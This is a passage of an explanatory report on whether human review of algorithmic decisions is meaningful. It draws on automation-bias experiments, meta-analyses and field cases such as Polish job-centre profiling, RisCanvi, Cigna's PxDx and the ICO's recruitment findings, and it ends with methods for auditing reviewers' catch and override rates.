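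The students with the computer made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to point out. They also made errors of commission, doing what it recommended although their training and the instruments contradicted it. A loan clerk makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the program didn't flag the file. She makes an error of commission if she refuses a good applicant because the program recommended it, although the bank statements support the application.

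These students could have checked the correct readings, so their errors did not come from a lack of information. This suggests that access to the full file may not be enough to make a review real. But watching gauges is not much like judging a person, and the experiment can't show how often a trained official would make the same errors.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a duty on providers is enough, because the reviewer's motivation and workplace also contribute to the bias. They add that the bias is hard to prove in any one case, since often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been.

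### Can people tell a good prediction from a bad one?

Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested the assumption behind oversight policies before Green surveyed those policies. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to read short descriptions of criminal defendants and estimate how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a risk-assessment algorithm's prediction.

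Participants who saw the algorithm's prediction were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. They could have matched it by copying its answer every time, so on balance their changes reduced accuracy. They also could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. This matters because a reviewer who is supposed to override only the bad predictions has to recognise them first.

Participants also used the algorithm differently depending on the defendant's race. Seeing its predictions led them to give higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. An audit of the algorithm alone would miss this effect, because it arises only when people use the algorithm.

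Green and Chen's second paper of that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, added loan applications and several ways of presenting the prediction. People with the algorithm generally predicted better than people without it. But under most conditions they relied on it no more when it was right than when it was wrong, and they again showed bias in how they used it.

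None of these participants was a judge or a loan officer, and they had only a few lines of text to read. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what an expert with a full file can do. They are better evidence against the idea that any attentive person can act as a check on a statistical prediction.

### Deference to machines, or to advice in general

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), they gave 605 participants in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The source made no significant difference to how much they deferred to it, and a second study with 904 participants gave the same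 result.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias in the sense of people deferring more to a machine than to a human adviser. Their comparison does not show how far people defer to advice in general. A bank clerk who follows a score as readily as a senior colleague's advice may still be relying on it too much.

The second study did find selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it matches what they already believe. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that the officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the study came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits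 scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the effect may also be weaker among officials than among the public.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's when estimating quantities and forecasting events. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate. Experienced professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. This suggests that experience can keep reviewers from deferring too much without improving their decisions.

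### Better than whom?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a bank clerk does when deciding after seeing a score.

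Hedges' g puts results from different tasks on a common scale by dividing the difference between two average results by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

It is tempting to conclude that adding a person to an AI system makes its decisions worse. The second figure doesn't show that, because "the better of the two" is sometimes the AI and sometimes the person. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with these shares of correct answers:

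| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, the AI alone did better than people alone, so people using the AI had to beat its 73%, and they didn't. For the birds, people alone did better, so people using the AI had to beat 81%. If they had classified 78% of the birds correctly, they would have improved on the AI but still counted as a loss. An average over many such experiments doesn't show whether a bank's clerks improve on its program.

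When the AI alone outperformed people alone, adding human involvement made its results worse by 0.54. When people alone were better, the combination beat them by 0.46, and so beat the AI by even more. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The Dutch regulator asks whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, but this evidence suggests it would be more useful to ask whether they would make it better than the algorithm does.

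Reviewers can have a respectable catch rate, which is the share of a system's wrong outputs that they correct, and still do more harm than good. By the same figures, the AI got 27 out of 100 hotel reviews wrong. If people corrected ten of these, they must also have spoiled 14 correct answers, because they ended up with 69 right. With the birds, they corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will therefore overrate them.

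The results of the 106 experiments varied greatly. Some participants were doctors, while others were students or online workers, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers chose may not represent practice. Accuracy is also only one purpose of review. Using the higher of two measured scores as the benchmark sets it slightly too high, because the higher score is more likely to have benefited from luck.

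### The same comparison with generative AI

Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team built AI agents that search for new experiments, read them and recalculate the averages. The October 2026 release covers 420 peer-reviewed papers, all on generative AI. Almost none were in the earlier analysis.

People with generative AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20.

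A nearly independent set of studies has therefore reproduced the 2024 pattern. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 at each stage, but mistakes in a few papers would be very unlikely to turn a loss into a gain. A more serious limitation here is that the experiments include writing and other creative work, in which people produce something with AI rather than review its decisions.

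Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. People also gained more when they and the AI handled separate parts of the task, which differs from having a person approve a finished decision.

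Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments must have used models now well behind the best. As systems improve, AI will do better alone on more tasks. Unless reviewers also improve, or have information the system lacks, they will reduce accuracy more often than they raise it.

### European professionals and a system known to discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment much closer to the work of a bank or a personnel department. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes it. The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. The same people received a small loan,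 which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. Their "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models were about 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair models, but they strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

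In one experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. They earned money according to how well one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

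The warning did not make them more cautious than the others. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice. They somewhat favoured women when deciding alone. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

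But the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Instead, they earned no more than colleagues who received no advice.

These findings look contradictory, and the Commission has emphasised different parts of them. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Ten months later, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers followed fair and unfair systems equally, and that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data. The group with the generic model made more than 5,700 choices, so a slight influence on each could change the overall result for women even if no individual professional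 seemed to follow the AI's advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is good) rather than automation bias. They also write that people overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. German and Italian professionals did prefer people of their own nationality. But these preferences influenced choices about equally with the fair model, the generic model and no model, so the experiment gives no sign that the AI made reviewers' biases stronger.

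The participants were experienced, which is rare in this research, but the task was artificial. They saw six facts about each of two applicants, had to choose one, and earned about €4 to €6. A real loan officer usually decides about one person at a time and might phone the applicant. The conflict between profit and fairness was realistic, however, because the discriminatory model was more accurate. The 13 professionals interviewed afterward put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, asked for better guidance on when to override the system, and said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

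### Biased advice on equally good candidates

People followed biased advice far more closely in a University of Washington experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 Americans recruited online, who screened résumés for 16 jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. For each job they saw five candidates and chose three to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, included to check whether participants were paying attention.

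Participants had four minutes per job, or about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match the pace of real screening. They had no recommendations the first time, and after that they saw recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated these recommendations instead of generating them with an AI system, and based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés.

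Since participants chose three people, they had to take more from one racial group than from the other. For the high-status jobs, the results were as follows:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
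| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. Only severe bias made them hold back, and then not by much.

The 90% figure means that in nine cases out of ten people chose two white candidates and one other, not that white candidates took 90% of the places. When the recommendations severely favoured white candidates, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and an equally qualified non-white candidate about 55%. The gap came entirely from the recommendations, since people choosing without them treated the groups alike.

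Participants with a low opinion of the AI were still sometimes swayed by its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased against those candidates. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant largely resisted severe bias that matched familiar stereotypes, but not severe bias in the opposite direction. Wilson and colleagues connect this with a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, which found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. People may notice familiar kinds of discrimination but miss unfamiliar ones.

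The experiment's design makes deference look stronger than it would be in many real reviews. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught an obvious mistake. Some might have missed one, since participants picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the choices even without the AI recommending it, and the researchers discarded those choices.

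Choosing among similar candidates is a realistic test of whether a reviewer can detect discrimination, because employers often have to do it. Each choice looks defensible on its own, so a recruiter who accepts two good white candidates has made no visible error.

The professionals in Italy and Germany resisted advice more than the Americans did, and several differences could explain this. They had more experience, the applicants differed in ways they cared about, and the researchers had shown them a summary of their own preferences before they began. Nobody has run both designs on the same people, so it is too early to attribute the result to professional experience alone. In the Washington data, participants who had hired or managed people were no less susceptible to the AI's bias, but few of them were probably professional recruiters.

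### Why reviewers fail to correct a system

Deference has the strongest support if it means only that people's decisions move towards the advice they receive. This happened in the flight simulator and very clearly in the Washington study. Even the reluctant professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment shifted towards the generic model's bias, so a bank can't assume that clerks who dislike the program are unaffected by it. The evidence that people defer to machines *because* they are machines is much weaker. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such effect in three studies, and professionals sometimes trust algorithms too little.

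Anchoring, a narrower explanation, means starting from a number or suggestion and adjusting too little from it, even while trying to think independently. It would fit Green and Chen's risk estimates and the near-perfect match between the AI and the participants in Washington. But people who anchor often reach the same answer as people who simply accept the advice. To tell them apart, researchers have to get some reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the system's, which changes the reviewers' task. Anchoring is therefore plausible here but has only indirect support.

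Evidence is mixed on selective override, where reviewers accept or reject advice according to their own prejudices. Green and Chen found it with race, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found it among the public but not among civil servants. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment acted on their preferences whether or not they had an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, which found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This could be sensible when the judgement is good, but it is a poor safeguard when the recommendations reflect the official's own prejudices, because the official will accept them.

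Reviewers often have no independent information. This explanation may matter most to the loan applicant, but it is the least tested, and few experiments give reviewers any such information. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw the same facts that the generic model had used. Several told the researchers that their value lay in assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. Skitka and colleagues showed that people can ignore good independent information, so supplying it is not enough. But the gains where people outperformed the AI suggest that a reviewer who knows more than the system can improve on it.

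The later experiments support Green's criticism of oversight policies when the system is better at the task than the reviewer, and when the reviewer has to notice discrimination one case at a time. They are weaker evidence against review by someone who can find out something new. None of them tested a clerk who phones the applicant, is told that the debt belongs to someone with the same name, and checks the date of birth. They also cannot show how often a clerk in a busy office would phone the applicant.

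## What reviewers do in real organisations

Outside the laboratory, it is easier to count how many of a system's results staff change than to know how many they should have changed. In three well-known European systems, staff reportedly overrode 5% of results or fewer. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what the staff were allowed to do, how much time they had and what happened to those who disagreed with the system.

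### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and picked the answers from fixed lists. The program combined 16 of these answers with eight facts already on file, added up points and recommended a profile. People in profile II had the widest choice of help, such as training and subsidised work. People in profile III, about a third of the total, could get hardly any help.

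Clerks had the final say but corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, according to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), which takes the figure from *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics that put the share at just under 1%. Clerks may have become more willing to correct profiles over time, or the two counts may cover different things, but both figures are very low.

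Clerks usually accepted the program's advice, even though 44% of local job centres in a government evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider each result in detail, though it doesn't say how much time they had. They also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Agreeing was less work too, because clerks had to write a justification only when they departed from the program's advice.

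The official rate still understates the clerks' influence. Some chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so no correction appeared in the statistics. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes how some clerks let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. A jobseeker's chances therefore depended partly on which kind of clerk she met.

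It is also unclear which profiles would have counted as wrong. The law called for help "appropriate" to each person's needs, but the ministry tuned the formula to produce fixed proportions, with 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. It later changed the target to 70% and 15%, again without telling the public. The ministry estimated that this change would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. By revising the formula, a few officials probably moved more people between profiles than did all the clerks who were supposed to check its results.

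The ministry defended profiling as a way to tailor help and spend money better, and it kept the formula secret because it said people would manipulate their answers. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because parliament, not the minister, should have specified which data it used. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' review was genuine. The government abolished the system the following year. While it ran, unemployed people had no right to learn its logic, challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention, so most of their protection came from clerks who reviewed the results in a hurry.

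### Parole and police protection in Spain

The Spanish regulator's parole example closely resembles RisCanvi, a real tool that prisons in Catalonia use. Psychologists, social workers and other staff interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter their findings, and a statistical model returns a low, medium or high risk of reoffending or of other harm. The judge then receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to Euronews (2024). Euronews cites an audit by the organisation Eticas that put the number of people affected at about 7,713 as of 2022.

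About 100 of the 750 people who work with RisCanvi are validators, who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered. They are free to disagree. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, insists that the result guides decisions but does not dictate them. He also says it matches the validators' decision "in 95% of cases, if not more".

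That is one official's estimate, given to a journalist. It covers the validators, not the judges, and does not include how long a validator spends on a case.

It is hard to tell whether the validators were right to agree so often. The accuracy figures come from a 2014 official report, and an outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. Even a reasonable tool would wrongly flag many people, because most released prisoners in the data did not reoffend. No validator could have known in advance which people were wrongly flagged. The department has since adjusted the thresholds, so the 82% and 95% figures may describe different versions of the tool.

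The researcher Castillo Ocaranza finds RisCanvi about as accurate as human experts. If so, more frequent overrides would not necessarily have produced better decisions. But he also finds it more lenient than the experts. If people who would be stricter on their own accept its result 19 times out of 20, the tool is probably changing their decisions.

The validators' formal freedom has legal consequences for prisoners. AlgorithmWatch explains that a prisoner would find it very difficult to appeal against RisCanvi's output, because judges consider that the prison administration made the decision. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that Article 22 "has a big hole for these cases". The SCHUFA judgment gives prisoners a new argument, because staff follow the score 95% of the time, which looks much like relying on it decisively. However, prisoners might have to make that argument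 under the EU's separate data rules for criminal justice rather than the GDPR.

Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers can override its score, but ABC News reports that they accept it 95% of the time. It also reports that 274 women registered in the system have since been killed, and that dozens of them had been rated at low or no risk. Some of those ratings may have been reasonable when officers approved them. Juan José López-Ossorio, a professor, told ABC News that risk varies over time and that all the institutions involved need to improve, not only the tool.

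*El Estado algorítmico*, a study of legal, technical and institutional documents, argues that human oversight of both tools is ineffective in practice. The agreement rates are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because the records look the same whether or not an officer weighed the evidence before agreeing.

### Doctors who signed 300,000 refusals

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, conducted these reviews.

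Cigna keeps a list of the tests and procedures it will pay for and the illnesses each one is covered for. A system called PxDx checks claims against the list and sends those that don't match to one of the company's doctors to be refused. The doctors have the formal power to decide, but according to former employees, they signed the refusals in batches without seeing patient records. One former employee said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

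According to internal records, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

Nobody has published an override rate for PxDx, and ProPublica could not establish how many of the claims that went through it were approved. The review time is more telling, because a doctor cannot assess in 1.2 seconds whether a patient needed a test, especially without the patient's file. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said these cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

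Muney defended the arrangement as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. Processing an ordinary medical refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests in question, so Cigna had previously just paid for many of them. When it considered adding one nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The system was worthwhile for Cigna because the reviewers worked quickly. Reviewing each claim carefully would have used up most or all of the savings.

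Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after a Cigna doctor refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer outside the company read his records and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

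Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that refusals came after treatment and so denied nobody care. In court, it argued that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Much of the evidence against Cigna comes from anonymous former employees, although the internal records and Muney's account support them.

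The litigation has not settled what the doctors did. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter, and these three plaintiffs had no such letter. They suspected that Cigna had concealed its use of the system but had no evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in suits against other insurers.

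The judge did let part of the case continue. According to Mondaq, Cigna had argued that it was free to use an algorithm to decide medical necessity, but the terms of the health plan reserved that decision to a "medical director". Courthouse News notes that a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. The argument is still useful to anyone drafting a contract or a law, because a promise that a specific kind of professional will make the decision gives the patient something to enforce, even where no statute like Article 22 exists.

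### Recruiters who read only the best applications

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 British employers about how they use automated tools to hire people. The main finding of its report, *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), is that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires.

Most of the employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions. A typical tool analyses written applications or skills tests and scores each candidate for "fit", using weights the recruiter has set. A hiring manager must then look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually choose who goes through to the next stage. The employers argued that a human was meaningfully involved because a manager selected the candidates.

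The *Meaningful human involvement* section of the ICO's findings explains why the regulator disagreed with this claim. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates ranked near the bottom.

Its case study is a tool that marks candidates green, amber or red and also lets the manager read their answers. The manager's training says to review everyone. In practice the manager treats the colours differently, with different legal results:

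| Candidate's colour | What the manager does | Who makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Looks at these candidates first and weighs up their answers | The manager |
| Amber | Reviews some of them | The manager, but only for those reviewed |
| Red | Glances at them before rejecting them | The tool |

The ICO expressly says that Article 22 applies to the red candidates because the manager has rubber-stamped their rejection. The result in the amber row follows from the same reasoning. Two people can therefore apply for the same job on the same day, be rejected by the same manager, and have different rights. The one whose answers nobody read is entitled to the safeguards for solely automated decisions, while the one whose answers the manager read is not, because a human made that decision.

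The red candidate is unlikely to learn that she has these rights, because the employer believes that it uses decision support and its records show that a manager clicked "reject". Managers at some of the employers were probably conscientious and spent hours on applications, but they spent those hours on the candidates who were likely to get the job.

The ICO says employers can either ensure that someone meaningfully considers every candidate, or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. In its example of adequate review, a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, can also see CVs, and then decides about each person. With thousands of applicants, this may take up most of the time the tool was meant to save. The ICO partly acknowledges this problem when it notes that employers buy these tools to reduce human labour.

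The 30-odd employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, which says its work was not an audit or investigation. It doesn't publish how many of them fell short. Volunteers may well be more confident in their practices than other firms. If so, the problem is likely to be more common elsewhere, but nobody can calculate a national rate from this group. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), the ICO has ordered some employers to fix their practices, and 16 companies have acted on its recommendations.

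The findings also cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In it, 84% said they checked the system's outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The assessment infers that true automated decision-making is uncommon, because many systems that organisations call "decision support" retain some human involvement. But the employers in the recruitment study also called their systems "decision support", and most of them were apparently wrong.

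### Reviewers who departed from the score

Staff do not always follow an automated recommendation. The best-known example comes from Allegheny County, where a child-welfare tool gives call screeners a score based on the family's records when they decide which reports to investigate. For a time, an unnoticed technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners had seen with the scores the tool should have shown.

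Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history themselves. Most laboratory experiments leave out reviewers like these, who have information the system lacks.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what a working tool would have produced, not one that misjudges whether the child was in danger. Screeners who catch a malfunction might still miss a bias in the tool when it works as designed.

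American judges also depart from risk scores often, with less encouraging results. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that the law changed how judges set bail but led to only a small rise in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

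In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright examined the same reform and found that judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. In those cases the overrides widened the racial gap. Stevenson found no increase in racial disparities in detention from the reform as a whole once she allowed for different trends in different parts of the state. Both findings can be true, because a judge's bail decision does not by itself determine who stays in jail.

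A judge may also depart from a score for a good reason unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a milder sentence. These overrides were mistakes if judged only as predictions of reoffending, but sentencing has other purposes too.

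### Why staff go along with a system

Caseload is the most obvious cause. Polish clerks lacked time to think about each profile, and British recruiters with many applications to review read the ones that looked promising. Cigna built the workload into its process. Its doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, and a doctor who stopped to ask for a patient's file would have lowered her figures.

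Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from disagreeing. A clerk who wrongly rejects a recommendation bears the blame alone, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation shares it with the program and everyone who approved it. This explains how Polish clerks could follow a tool they thought so little of. The trainer made the risk explicit by warning them that the ministry would check their corrections, an episode the Dutch regulator cites.

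Extra paperwork has a similar effect, and is often well meant. Requiring reviewers to give reasons for an override creates a record and discourages arbitrary decisions. But if they can agree without giving reasons, disagreeing takes more work, and a clerk with a full waiting room will notice the difference. An employer that wants both the record and honest reviews could require a short reason in either case, though this would slow everyone down.

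None of these pressures is decisive. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval and still resisted bad scores, perhaps because they had better information and regarded the decision as their own. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) criticises earlier research in *How Context Matters* for focusing on the limits of the human mind. She finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shape how front-line staff in the Polish job centres oversee a system. That seems to explain the field evidence better than automation bias alone, but the evidence comes from observing whole workplaces. Nobody tested separate changes in the Polish job centres, such as giving staff more time or dropping the written justification, so we can't tell which would have helped most.

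### What a low override rate leaves open

A low override rate may only mean that the system is usually right. The reviewer may also have influenced the result before the system produced it, as some Polish clerks did through the answers they selected. RisCanvi's staff do this openly, because the model uses their assessments of the prisoner. Validators who agree with the model are therefore partly agreeing with their colleagues.

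A higher rate of changed results does not prove that the review is real either. Suppose a recruitment tool marks 100 candidates green and 700 red. The manager reads the green applications carefully and turns down 60 of them, then rejects all 700 red applications without reading them. She has changed 60 of 800 results, or 7.5%, a higher rate than in Poland or Spain. But no candidate marked red had any chance of a human changing the result. An investigator should ask for separate rates for favourable and unfavourable results.

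Signs of work other than changed decisions also help show whether reviewers are assessing cases. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for such a sign when it asked whether Uber's staff had spoken to the drivers. Reviewers who actually assess cases will open files, request missing documents and sometimes spend much longer on one case than another. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case is therefore stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than RisCanvi's 95% agreement rate, even though nobody knows how often Cigna's doctors disagreed with the system.

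## Testing and improving a review arrangement

Outsiders can only infer what a company's reviewers achieve, using review times and override rates. The company can find out directly because it has the files and logs and decides which cases each reviewer gets.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a bank's program issues 1,000 refusals, 80 of them wrong. Two clerks, Anna and Ben, each review all 1,000 and overturn 20. Anna corrects 16 wrong refusals and overturns four correct ones. Ben chooses his 20 at random. Since 8% of the refusals are wrong, he corrects 1.6 of them on average.

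| | Anna | Ben (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 16 | 1.6 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 2% |
| Correct refusals overturned | 4 | 18.4 |
| Wrong decisions left afterwards | 68 | 96.8 |

Anna and Ben have the same override rate, but Anna catches only one in five wrong refusals, and Ben one in fifty. Ben also leaves the bank with more wrong decisions than the program made alone, because most of his overrides turn a correct refusal into a bad loan.

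The last row gives a bad loan and a wrongful refusal equal weight, which the bank and its applicants may both dispute. Reporting them separately is better. In its experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates "corrective" overrides, which fix an error, from "detrimental" ones, which turn a correct result into an error, and divides agreements in the same way.

The bank can't test or improve its review arrangement until it has decided what counts as a wrong refusal. A refusal based on the debt of someone with the same name is easy to classify, but a borderline one is harder. One workable standard is to count a refusal as wrong if an experienced panel would have made the loan, given the full file, the applicant's own account and plenty of time. This measures agreement with the panel rather than whether the refusal was actually wrong, so the bank should set the standard before it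 sees any results.

### Which cases a person sees, and for how long

The test starts with a map of every route from application to answer, marking the last point at which a person could change the result. The map should come from the system's logs, not the written procedure. The British recruiters, for example, were trained to review every candidate but skimmed the red ones. If the logs show that clerks opened only 700 of the 1,000 refused files before the letters went out, and errors are spread evenly, then 24 of the 80 wrong refusals were sent without a clerk opening the file, and even perfect review of the other files would catch only 70% of the errors.

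The next test is whether reviewers have enough time for each case. A clerk who handles 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, even without breaks or phone calls. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software work, recommends checking that the time available is more than a competent reviewer needs. The bank can measure the time needed by having experienced staff decide a few dozen applications without the program.

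The average can mislead, though, because it doesn't show how the clerk divided the time. A clerk might spend 20 seconds on each of 350 files and about six minutes on each of the other 50, which could be sensible if those 50 are the doubtful ones. The bank should therefore check which files got more time. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of lapsed attention.

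### Checking agreements as well as overrides

For each case, the log should record any view the clerk formed before seeing the program's output, the output itself, her decision, the documents she opened, the time she took and any later correction. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's initial view matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice or simply agreed with it.

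Managers tend to recheck overrides because there are few of them and they look like exceptions. Rechecking Anna's 20 overrides would show that 16 were right, but not that she let 64 errors through among the 980 refusals she accepted. To detect those errors, the bank has to draw a random sample of the refusals she accepted and have someone decide those cases again without seeing the score or her decision.

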